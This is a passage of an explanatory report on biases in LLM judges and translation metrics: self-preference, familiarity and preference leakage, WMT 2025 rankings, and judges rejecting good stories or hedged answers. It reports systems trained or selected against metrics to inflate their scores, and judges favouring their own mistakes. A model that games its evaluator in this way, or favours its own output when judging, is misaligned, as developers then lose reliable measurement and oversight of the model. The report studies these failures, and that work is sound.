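Wataoka and colleagues then tested whether perplexity could explain the bias. They computed the perplexity of both answers in each battle, grouped the battles by the difference, and compared how often the judge and the voters chose each answer. Four of the six judges they could test favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than voters did. At the same perplexity gap, four of the six chose their own answers about as often as other answers. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which had written none of the answers, also favoured low perplexity more than people did.

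Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges favour their own text because it is familiar. But their evidence for this explanation excludes GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because OpenAI did not release the necessary probabilities. They also did not control for length, which affects both perplexity and judges' verdicts.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) tested GPT-4, using probabilities from an older OpenAI model to calculate perplexity. GPT-4 and human experts rated the same 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. For each coherence rating, the table gives the average perplexity of the summaries that received it and of the articles they summarised.

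| Coherence rating | Summaries, rated by GPT-4 | Summaries, rated by experts | Articles, summaries rated by GPT-4 | Articles, summaries rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Experts also rated more predictable summaries slightly higher, but the trend was much steeper for GPT-4. Some of the difference could come from GPT-4 giving its top mark to fewer summaries, since a small group can have a more extreme average. That doesn't easily explain why GPT-4, unlike the experts, also gave higher marks to summaries of predictable articles, even though coherence ratings are not about the article's wording.

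Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured the effect against human scores for each text:

$$\text{likelihood bias} = \rho\big(\log P(\text{text}),\ \text{judge's score} - \text{human score}\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. A positive value means the judge tends to overrate probable text. On sentences that describe a set of data, GPT-3.5 had a bias of 0.43 for relevance and 0.26 for fluency. The difference makes sense, because fluent text is more predictable, while a predictable sentence can easily leave out the facts it should report.

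To reduce the bias, Ohi and colleagues added eight training examples, with their human scores, to the judge's prompt. They chose the examples that showed the bias most strongly, where the judge overrated high-likelihood text or underrated low-likelihood text. For comparison, they also ran each judge with eight random examples.

| Task and judge | Bias, random examples | Bias, chosen examples | Correlation with people, random | Correlation with people, chosen |
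|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing data, GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Describing data, Llama 2 13B | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Correcting grammar, GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Correcting grammar, Llama 2 13B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

All the results improved, but the only clearly significant change in the table is the rise from 0.48 to 0.58. GPT-3.5's bias barely fell in that case, so the chosen examples may have helped in some way other than reducing bias, such as by showing the judge how strictly people rate text.

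The likelihood a judge assigns to a text explains only a modest part of its verdict. In tests that mixed languages, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared a judge's preferences with the difference in log-perplexity between two answers. The correlations were about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. When an English and a Chinese answer had equal perplexity, the judge still leaned towards the English one.

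### Familiarity or self-recognition

A rival explanation is that a judge favours its own text because it recognises it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 which of two news summaries they had written and, separately, which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. All three models also preferred their own summaries more than quality can explain, since their preferences conflict. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time, at least one of them must be biased.

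Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles raised their self-recognition above 90%, and self-preference rose in proportion. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between the two. Panickssery and colleagues caution that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. The recognition and preference tests also have nearly the same format, so a model trained to pick its own summary in one may do the same in the other.

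The two accounts make different predictions for some experiments but not for others.

| Experiment | If judges favour familiar text | If judges favour text they recognise as theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a judge's text with equally probable text by others | No self-preference | Self-preference remains |
| Change the author's name on the same text | No effect | The preference follows the name |
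| Replace a few words in the judge's answer | Self-preference falls | Self-preference falls |
| Rewrite the rival's answer in the judge's style | Self-preference falls | Self-preference falls |

Studies conflict on whether judges still favour their own text over other text they find equally probable. Wataoka and colleagues found little such self-preference in chat answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the quarter of outputs that each judge found most probable. On its scale, where 1 means no self-preference, judges scored 1.48 for code but only 1.03 for health questions. The code score was 1.88 when the judge recognised its output. However, probability can still vary within that quarter, so a judge's own text may have been more probable than the other text in it.

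The name attached to a text affects how judges rate it. In one set of results from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave their own work an average of 5.16 when it carried their name and 4.60 when it carried another's. They gave other models' work 5.09 under the judge's name and 4.52 under its real author's name. Changing the label therefore shifted the average by more than half a point, while changing the true author shifted it by less than a tenth of a point. Familiarity cannot explain the label's effect, because the text was the same under both labels. Without labels, judges' preference for their own work was no longer significant after correcting for quality and for how strict each judge was. In the study by Panickssery and colleagues, swapping the names reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one collection of articles and had no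 clear effect on the other.

Hiding model names from judges is sensible but may do little to stop them favouring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. When the judges were told which model had written each answer, this bias fell by about 8%.

### Rewording the answers

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise which model had written an answer. Models read passages of about 4,200 words, answered multiple-choice questions about them and gave a reason for each choice. The researchers then focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the competing answer was right, so that any vote for the judge's own answer was a mistake.

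Another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This led all four judges in the table to judge more of these pairs correctly and to recognise fewer of their own answers.

| Judge | Correct verdicts, original | Correct verdicts, two synonyms | Own text recognised, original | Own text recognised, two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
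| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The rewording does not seem to have made the answers worse. Thirty people compared 500 answers with their reworded versions and found no difference in quality, and the same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer.

Mahbub and Feng see this as evidence for self-recognition. But swapping in a less expected word also makes a text less probable, so a preference for familiar text would produce the same result. Some of the figures fit that explanation better. Mistral Small hardly ever recognised its own text, yet it made the most mistakes in its own favour and improved the most. In a similar test with code, they had another model rewrite a judge's faulty programs in a different style without changing what the programs did. When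 Llama 3.3 70B judged its own programs against correct ones by GPT-3.5, the rewriting raised its share of correct verdicts from 23% to 55%, while its self-recognition stayed at about 14%. Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have used only about 22 programs, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

The other rewording experiment contradicts both accounts, at least in their simple forms. The judge paraphrased the rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. This should have made them equally familiar and hard to tell apart, but self-preference increased. Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that, with no difference in style, the judge chose on content and favoured the option it had already picked when it answered the question itself.

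Agreement also makes self-recognition harder to measure. A judge that has no memory of writing either answer can guess which is its own by choosing the one it agrees with. That alone would make recognition and preference correlate, as they did (at 0.63) in the pairs where the judge was wrong.

### Better answers and hard questions

A judge that prefers its own answer is often correct, because a strong model writes better answers than most of its rivals. To separate justified preference from bias, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where a program can check each answer. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

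The researchers took the problems on which exactly one of the two answers was correct and measured how often a judge was right when it voted for its own answer. On mathematics, these votes were right about 97% of the time for the largest Qwen judge and 95% for a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters. On the other two tasks, the rate was between 81% and 89%. Models that were better at solving the problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three tasks.

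When the same Qwen judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it chose its own 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Most of its votes for itself could still be justified, because it was seldom wrong. Suppose only one of the two answers is correct on each of 100 problems, and the judge's is correct on 96. If it chooses its own answer on 95 of those and on 86% of the other four, about 97% of its votes for itself are justified. A developer who used this judge to find the same model's mistakes would miss most of them.

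Voting for a wrong answer is still not proof of self-preference. A question that a model gets wrong is usually one it finds hard, and it may judge everyone's answers to that question badly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They took a pair in which the judge's answer was worse than the reference answer, and replaced it with a stand-in, an answer by another model that was also worse than the reference. If $s$ is the probability that the judge votes against the reference answer, then

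$$\text{self-preference} = s(\text{judge's own worse answer}) - s(\text{stand-in's worse answer})$$

The table shows some of their results. The figures for the stand-ins follow from the published differences.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for the stand-in's | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
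| Llama 3.1 8B, general requests | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier papers, making 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the results that had suggested self-preference remained statistically significant. On average, 89.6% of the measured effect also appeared with the stand-ins. On the two collections of news articles used by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for other models' inferior summaries more often than for their own.

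Some self-preference remained, especially in the larger Qwen models and on open-ended tasks. It was still significant in all six tests of translation and truthfulness. For these tasks, Roytburg and colleagues used three other language models to decide which answer was better, so the result is less secure than it would be with human ratings. The results from tests with known answers are limited because strong judges make few mistakes. The Qwen2.5 72B result for mathematics is based on only 20 mistakes.

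The control also removes any preference for familiar text that applies equally to the stand-in's answer. Language models often write alike, so a judge may find a stand-in's answer nearly as predictable as its own. The experiment therefore shows that most judges show little special favour to their own mistakes, but it does not test whether they overrate predictable text in general.

Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning before judging reduces this bias. In the study by Chen, Wei and colleagues, judges voted for their own wrong answers less often if they wrote out long reasoning first. Roytburg and colleagues, using the stand-in control, found no consistent benefit, and some Qwen judges became more biased. For tasks without a correct answer, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge's scores with those of a panel of other models, because a judge may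 score its own text higher through bias or because the text is better. This method misses any bias that the panel shares with the judge.

### Preference leakage

Developers often train a new model on answers written by an established one. If the established model or a related one later acts as judge, it may favour the new model because the new model has learned its style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two small models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained models' answers to Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval prompts.

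The leakage score is the average percentage by which a student's win rate when its own teacher judges exceeds its average win rate across both teachers. It was 23.6% for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. If the effect is the same for both teachers and there are no ties, each teacher picks its own student about 62% of the time in a contest that would otherwise be even. The score was 16.4% when the teachers were Llama and Gemini, but about zero when they were GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because those two have similar preferences.

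Leakage became weaker as the link between teacher and judge became more distant.

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series | 8.9% |
| An older series from the same company | 2.8% |

The effect also depended on how the student learned. It was 23.6% when the student imitated the teacher's answers and 5.2% when the student trained on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers.

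Self-recognition is an unlikely explanation for this result. The judges did no better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers. A small classifier trained for the task told the three sets of students apart 82% of the time, so the students' text carried traces of their teachers. In a repeat of the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. The judges seem to have responded to features of the text without recognising where they came from, as the familiarity account predicts.

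Evidence from public leaderboards is thin. Three Vicuna chatbots, which Li and colleagues count as trained on GPT-4's output, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, than on Arena. Three models are too few to rule out other causes. Hardly any developers say which models generated their training data, so someone choosing a judge often can't check whether it is related to the models it will rank.

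### A taste that people share

People also tend to prefer what is familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found this tendency in the human ratings of text that developers use for training, and called it typicality bias. Their main result, as described in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), is that raters favoured answers to which a base model, one not yet trained as an assistant, gave higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct. Probable answers may also be clearer, so some of this preference could be reasonable.

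Training on such ratings amplifies the preference. Suppose raters reward an answer for its quality, $q(y)$, plus a bonus for being probable, $\alpha \log p(y)$. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for a model tuned on preferences gives

$$p_+(y) \propto p(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally good and the original model is three times as likely to produce one as the other, the tuned model with $\alpha = \beta$ is nine times as likely to. Zhang and colleagues argue that this effect is a major reason why chatbots give such similar answers. Collecting more ratings does not help, because the raters themselves prefer familiar text. Judges and reward models trained on the same kind of data can learn the same preference.

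A judge that shares people's taste for familiar text looks better when researchers check it against human votes. Suppose one answer in each pair is really better, and in half of the pairs it is also the more familiar one. Suppose also that 80% of people choose the better answer when it is more familiar, and that people split evenly when it is less familiar. The table compares three judges.

| Judge | Agrees with a voter | Picks the better answer |
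|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better answer | 65% | 100% |
| Picks the better answer 80% of the time, whichever is familiar | 59% | 80% |
| Always picks the more familiar answer | 65% | 50% |

A judge that ignores quality and picks the more familiar answer agrees with voters as often as a judge that always picks the better answer, and more often than a good but imperfect judge. If familiarity swayed voters slightly more, so that only 40% chose the better answer when it was the less familiar one, the judge that ignores quality would agree with them 70% of the time, and the perfect judge 60%.

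## Machine translation: real improvements that automatic scores miss

Some judges in the November 2026 Arena study missed real differences between chatbots. Researchers have recorded such misses for much longer in machine translation. The yearly machine translation conference WMT has run contests since 2006 in which people rate the competing systems, so researchers can check automatic scores against human ratings.

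### Three kinds of score

BLEU compares a translation with a reference, which is a person's translation of the same text. If $p_n$ is the share of the translation's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ lowers the score of translations shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "The committee postponed the vote until Friday". The translation "The committee postponed the vote until Monday" gets the day wrong but scores 0.81. "The committee put off the vote until Friday" is correct but scores only 0.41, because "put off" breaks up the matching sequences. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set and multiply it by 100. A related score, ChrF, counts sequences of characters instead of words.

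COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings. It takes the source text, the translation and the reference, and predicts the rating a person would give. A version called COMET-src works without a reference. Newer metrics of this kind include xCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi.

GEMBA is a prompt for grading translations with a general-purpose language model. WMT uses a version that doesn't need reference translations and is modelled on the procedure its human annotators follow.

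### Microsoft's 3,344 comparisons

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of whether automatic scores pick the better of two systems. Between 2018 and 2021, Microsoft paid bilingual raters to score translations from 0 to 100. The raters saw the source text but no reference translation, and scored about 500 sentences from each system in a comparison. This produced 2.3 million ratings and 3,344 pairs of systems. A metric's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the system it scores higher also has the higher average human rating.

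| Pairs of systems | Number | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 74.6% | 83.4% |
| People saw a significant difference (p < 0.05) | 1,717 | 88.2% | 96.5% |
| – a very clear one (p < 0.001) | 1,176 | 94.6% | 99.2% |
| – a less clear one (p between 0.001 and 0.05) | 541 | 74.3% | 90.6% |
| – on parliamentary debates | 78 | 61.5% | 93.6% |

In 203 of the 1,717 system pairs with a significant difference, BLEU was higher for the system that people liked less. The median gap in those cases was 1.3 points, which is within the one to two points that researchers commonly trust. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain all of these reversals, since people's preference was very clear in about 64 of them.

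A careful developer also runs a significance test on the metric's scores and treats small differences as ties. This makes the remaining verdicts more reliable but creates false negatives. With such a test, BLEU found no significant difference in 378 of the 1,717 pairs, or 22%, and COMET in 204, or 12%. (Some of BLEU's 203 reversals are among the 378, because the wrong system's lead was small.)

Most of these pairs involved English and another widely used language, so the figures may not hold for rarer languages.

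### What a missed improvement costs

Suppose a team builds 100 new models, each better than its current one by margins like those in the 541 less clear pairs. BLEU would score about 26 of them below the current model, and COMET about nine. If the team discards every model that scores lower, it wastes the money it spent training them, and its customers keep a worse translator. It may also conclude that the methods behind those models do not work. The team would not discover its mistake, because nobody pays people to rate models that have already been rejected.

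Microsoft may have discarded better translation models because BLEU missed their improvements. Its developers used BLEU to decide which new models were worth a human evaluation. BLEU agreed with human raters on 160 of 161 pairs made up of an older and a newer Microsoft model, but on only 223 of 246 pairs that set a Microsoft model against another company's. COMET did about equally well on both, with 158 and 242. BLEU's near-perfect record on Microsoft's own models could be because the improvements it missed never reached the raters. But nearly every metric did well on those pairs, so they may have been easy. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues call the evidence indirect, since a proper test would need human ratings of the discarded models.

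The same problem can affect a whole field. A survey they cite found that 98.8% of machine translation papers used BLEU.

### References that reward literal wording

Reference translations are one cause of these misses. According to Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, Freitag and colleagues showed in 2020 that references combined with word-matching metrics can penalise techniques known to improve translations in human judgments. Translators often stay close to the wording and sentence structure of the original, so a system that translates literally will share more phrases with the reference than one that writes natural sentences. Making a system's output more natural can therefore lower its BLEU score.

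People can have the same bias if they judge translations by comparing them with a reference. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirms earlier findings that crowd workers favour literal machine output and rate human translations lower when they diverge from the reference. Microsoft avoided this by showing its raters the source text and not a reference.

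Learned metrics depend less on the exact wording. COMET-src, which uses no reference, was right on 83.2% of the 3,344 pairs, almost the same as COMET.

### Two rankings at WMT 2025

Another cause is that many metrics separate good systems from bad ones but not the best systems from good ones. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found in *Tangled up in BLEU* that including a few very weak systems makes a metric appear to agree with people more than it does, which also happens with chatbot judges. Even when two systems were three to five BLEU points apart, people saw no significant difference or preferred the lower-scoring one about a quarter of the time.

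WMT 2025 shows how newer metrics perform on strong systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the preliminary ranking that the organisers published in August. For most languages, this ranking, called AutoRank, averages five scores: GEMBA with GPT-4.1 as judge, GEMBA with Cohere's Command A, MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi. The final ranking, based on human evaluation, followed in November in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). For most languages, annotators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100.

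The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ranking, calculated from the published scores of the 19 systems that people evaluated for Czech and the 18 for Egyptian Arabic.

| Score | English to Czech | English to Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA, GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| GEMBA, Command A | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| MetricX | 0.55 | −0.43 |
| xCOMET | 0.40 | −0.56 |
| CometKiwi | 0.33 | −0.83 |
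| AutoRank (all five) | 0.80 | −0.27 |

For Czech, the two judges ranked the systems almost as people did, while the metrics trained on human ratings did much worse. GPT-4.1 ranked its own translations second and people ranked them sixth, but this was not obviously self-preference, since Command A ranked them first.

For Egyptian Arabic, the three trained metrics ranked the systems in nearly the reverse of the human order. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and books, instead of the Egyptian dialect. CometKiwi does not account for the requested language. The GEMBA prompt names it, but GPT-4.1 as judge still greatly underestimated the problem. It gave AutoRank's top system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, 75.0 and its own translations 84.1, while the human scores were 3.2 and 77.0.

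AutoRank also helped decide which systems people would evaluate, because the organisers could afford only about 18 per language. IRB-MT, a small system, was 22nd in the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic, and people evaluated it only because the rules reserved places for small open models. They ranked it sixth among the systems. Some of the larger models that AutoRank placed just above it, but that people didn't evaluate, might also have done well. WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every entry in its 2026 contest.

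By 2026, developers were moving from trained metrics to language-model judges. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that xCOMET and MetricX no longer track human evaluation well, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge instead. In WMT 2026 figures given by *Hy-MT3* (2026), judges clearly beat older metrics, though the gap was modest for ranking whole systems. On a measure of how closely a metric's confidence that one system is better matches human confidence, the best evaluator scored 0.924 and ChrF scored 0.890. These scores are compatible with the Czech result if many of the pairs of systems were easy to rank.

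### Systems tuned to the metric

AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with seven billion parameters, first for every language pair in the human evaluation except English to Bhojpuri. People ranked it second among the systems for Russian, seventh for Japanese and joint 12th for Egyptian Arabic. They put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which AutoRank had ranked eighth for Egyptian Arabic, in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs.

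The likely reason is that Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it with xCOMET and GEMBA as the reward, where InstructGPT's developers used a reward model. A model trained this way learns to translate better where the metric is right, but it also learns whatever the metric wrongly rewards. AutoRank used a smaller version of xCOMET and a different judge for GEMBA, but related metrics tend to share mistakes.

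Other teams used metrics to choose among finished translations, which inflates scores just as publishing only the luckiest of many variants does on Arena. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus an independent error, each with a standard deviation of one point across translations. A system that writes ten translations of each sentence and keeps the highest-scoring one gains about 2.2 points on the metric but only 1.1 points in quality. A rival that improves quality by 1.5 points without using the metric gains only 1.5 points on it, so the rival ranks lower despite being better.

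Laniqo, which used metrics to help choose its output, seems to be an example. For Czech, xCOMET ranked it second of 19 systems, but people ranked it 17th and both GEMBA judges ranked it last.

Cohere entered both Command A, a general model, and CommandA-WMT, a version tuned for the contest that also chose among several candidate translations. People evaluated both for eight language pairs. The tuned version had the better AutoRank in all eight, but people found it clearly better in only three (English to Czech, English to Ukrainian and Czech to Ukrainian). They found it clearly worse in two, and the other three showed no clear difference. For Egyptian Arabic, the tuned version had a better AutoRank than the general model (4.1 versus 8.6, where 1 is best) but a lower human score (34.6 versus 74.0).

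A developer who tunes a system to a metric can get real improvements, and Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the small open systems for ten language pairs. But the developer can no longer use that metric to measure how large the improvement is. GEMBA's good results may not last either, since Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues note that some teams had already used it as a training reward.

### Where human translations stood

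The WMT organisers also had the two GEMBA judges score the professional translations used as references, which are not included in AutoRank. For Egyptian Arabic, the judges' average score for the human translation was 73.0, lower than for ten of the systems, but annotators ranked it first. For Czech, at least eleven systems scored above the human translation, which annotators ranked fourth, level with the third-placed system. A developer who relied on these judges would have concluded that many systems were better than professional translators when, according to the annotators, few or none were.

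The Icelandic result was similar. The human translation had one of the lowest GEMBA scores of any language, 72.9, but annotators ranked it alone in first place, ten points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Command A gave the human translation a score 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, perhaps because Cohere did not design Command A for Icelandic.

The judges did not always underrate human translations. The human translation into Russian had the lowest GEMBA score of all, 69.7, and annotators also ranked it behind nine systems. Annotators put the human translation in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had one. Professional agencies produced these translations, but without the repeated checking that a published book or a court document would get. Annotators' own tastes may also have lowered some of the scores.

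### How far to trust the human ranking

Human ratings depend on who gives them and what they are asked to do, so a metric that disagrees with people is not necessarily wrong. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared professional translators' and crowd workers' ratings of the same translations and found that some automatic metrics outperformed the crowd workers. It also cites research that traces false claims of human-level machine translation to poor human evaluation.

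WMT 2025 used better-qualified annotators, but Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues found that agreement between them varied widely by language. The correlation between annotators who scored the same passages was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. Given the high figure for Egyptian Arabic, a few careless annotators are unlikely to have caused the reversal there. For English to Czech, the organisers list only one annotator, so it is unknown how far a second would have agreed with the ranking that the GEMBA judges matched so closely.

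The results for Serbian show how annotators' habits can affect a ranking. People write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin script, and the task required Cyrillic. Some annotators marked every word of a Latin-script translation as an error, but their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90.

A translation researcher therefore re-annotated 40 documents from the human translator and eight systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro still ranked above the human translation, but Claude 4 and an online translation service did notably worse than before. The researcher also marked passages that departed from the original wording, kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. These passages made up 5.7% of the words in the output of GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, 4.2% in the human translation, and about 1% or less for several of the other systems. Under the official procedure, annotators mark only errors, so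 a system that starts to translate more idiomatically may get little credit for it even from human annotators.

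## Good answers and good prose that judges reject

Judges can reject individual texts that people find good, just as automatic scores can miss a better translation system over a whole test set. This matters most when a developer acts on each verdict, such as by withholding every answer the judge rejects or by rewarding a model in training only for answers the judge accepts. These mistakes usually go unnoticed, as they do with rejected translation models.

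### How most rejections can be mistakes

Suppose people would call 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers good, and a judge rejects 20% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good answers** | 720 | 180 |
| **Bad answers** | 60 | 40 |

Of the judge's 220 rejections, 180 (82%) are mistakes. The judge rejects bad answers twice as often as good ones, but good answers are nine times as common. If $g$ is the share of outputs that are good, and the judge rejects a share $f$ of the good ones and $r$ of the bad ones, then

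$$\text{share of rejections that are mistakes} = \frac{g f}{g f + (1-g)\, r}$$

The overall agreement rate doesn't show this. The judge and people agree on 76% of the answers, but nearly all of that agreement comes from the 720 good answers that the judge accepted.

The formula also means that the same judge's rejections become less trustworthy as generators improve. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, an LLM judge and two of the researchers marked GPT-4o's answers against official ones. The judge and the researchers agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge rejected 15% of the correct answers, often because they were less specific than the official answer, and accepted 3% of the incorrect ones. GPT-4o was right 72% of the time, and 28% of the judge's rejections were mistakes. If the generator were right 95% of the time and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about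 75% of the rejections would be mistakes.

The judge also underestimated GPT-4o's accuracy by ten points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for a judge's error rates when estimating a generator's accuracy. This can correct the average, but it doesn't identify which rejected answers were good.

### Short stories

Fiction is hard to judge because it has no answer key. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked eight writers and writing teachers how to recognise creative fiction, and condensed their suggestions into 14 yes-or-no tests. One test is whether the ending feels earned, and another is whether the story avoids clichés. Ten other experts, including literary agents, then applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve had appeared in the *New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36, with each model writing one story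 of similar length from a one-sentence summary of each *New Yorker* story.

Three experts read each story without being told who wrote it. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%. The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests (a kappa of 0.41), but the total number of tests each expert passed a story on had a correlation of 0.69 between experts.

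The same three models then acted as judges. Their average kappas with the experts' majority verdict were 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude. A judge with a kappa of 0 is as likely to fail work the experts passed as work they failed. Making it more lenient would not help, because it would still pass good and bad work at the same rate. The highest kappa on any single test was GPT-4's 0.31, for avoiding clichés.

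The experts may not have judged the stories on quality alone. They recognized more than 80% of the GPT stories as machine-written, and a dislike of machine writing could have lowered their marks.

Machine fiction has improved a great deal since then. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) had 28 expert writers and 131 other readers compare human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which. It reports that models fine-tuned on high-quality books wrote at an expert level. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human raters found human and machine stories about equally good. The machine stories were significantly better on only two of 11 dimensions, authenticity and elaboration.

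Judges still don't match the experts. The judge in that study differed significantly from the human raters on all 11 dimensions and favoured the machine stories. On at least six dimensions, including originality, it gave every machine story full marks. Such a judge would almost never reject a good machine story, but it also couldn't detect a poor one, and it would rank both above a good human story. The study used different stories and criteria from *Art or Artifice?*, so comparing their results cannot show how much judges improved between the two studies.

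Judges do better with summaries, except on fluency. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) tested two judges that agreed with experts much more than crowd workers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, their agreement with the experts was negative, and they gave much lower marks than the experts did. Agreement on fluency rose to an alpha between 0.42 and 0.60 with probes, which are simple models trained to predict the experts' ratings from a judge's internal activity. That activity therefore carried information about fluency that the judges' scores did not. Probes require expert ratings for training and access to the model's internal activity. Alpha also combines errors from rating good summaries too low and poor ones too high, so it doesn't show how many clumsy summaries the probes would accept.

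### Answers that admit doubt

Developers try to train chatbots to say when they are unsure. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether judges penalise them for it. The researchers took 1,000 of GPT-4's answers to factual questions, 844 of which people had marked correct. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure" without changing the content, and people checked the results. Five judges were then given the right answer and marked each version as correct or incorrect. The table includes two attempts to stop Llama 3 70B from penalising expressions of uncertainty.

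| Judge | Correct answers rejected, plain | Correct answers rejected, hedged | Wrong answers accepted, plain | Wrong answers accepted, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 26.3% | 17.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.3% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.4% | 22.6% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 52.2% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.2% | 8.2% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| – warned about hedges | 6.4% | 10.7% | 24.4% | 16.0% |
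| – reasoning first | 6.4% | 20.0% | 21.8% | 17.3% |

(The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favoured hedged answers. Its separate results for the two question collections show the usual penalty, so the main results probably have that judge's figures for correct and wrong answers swapped. The table uses the separate results.)

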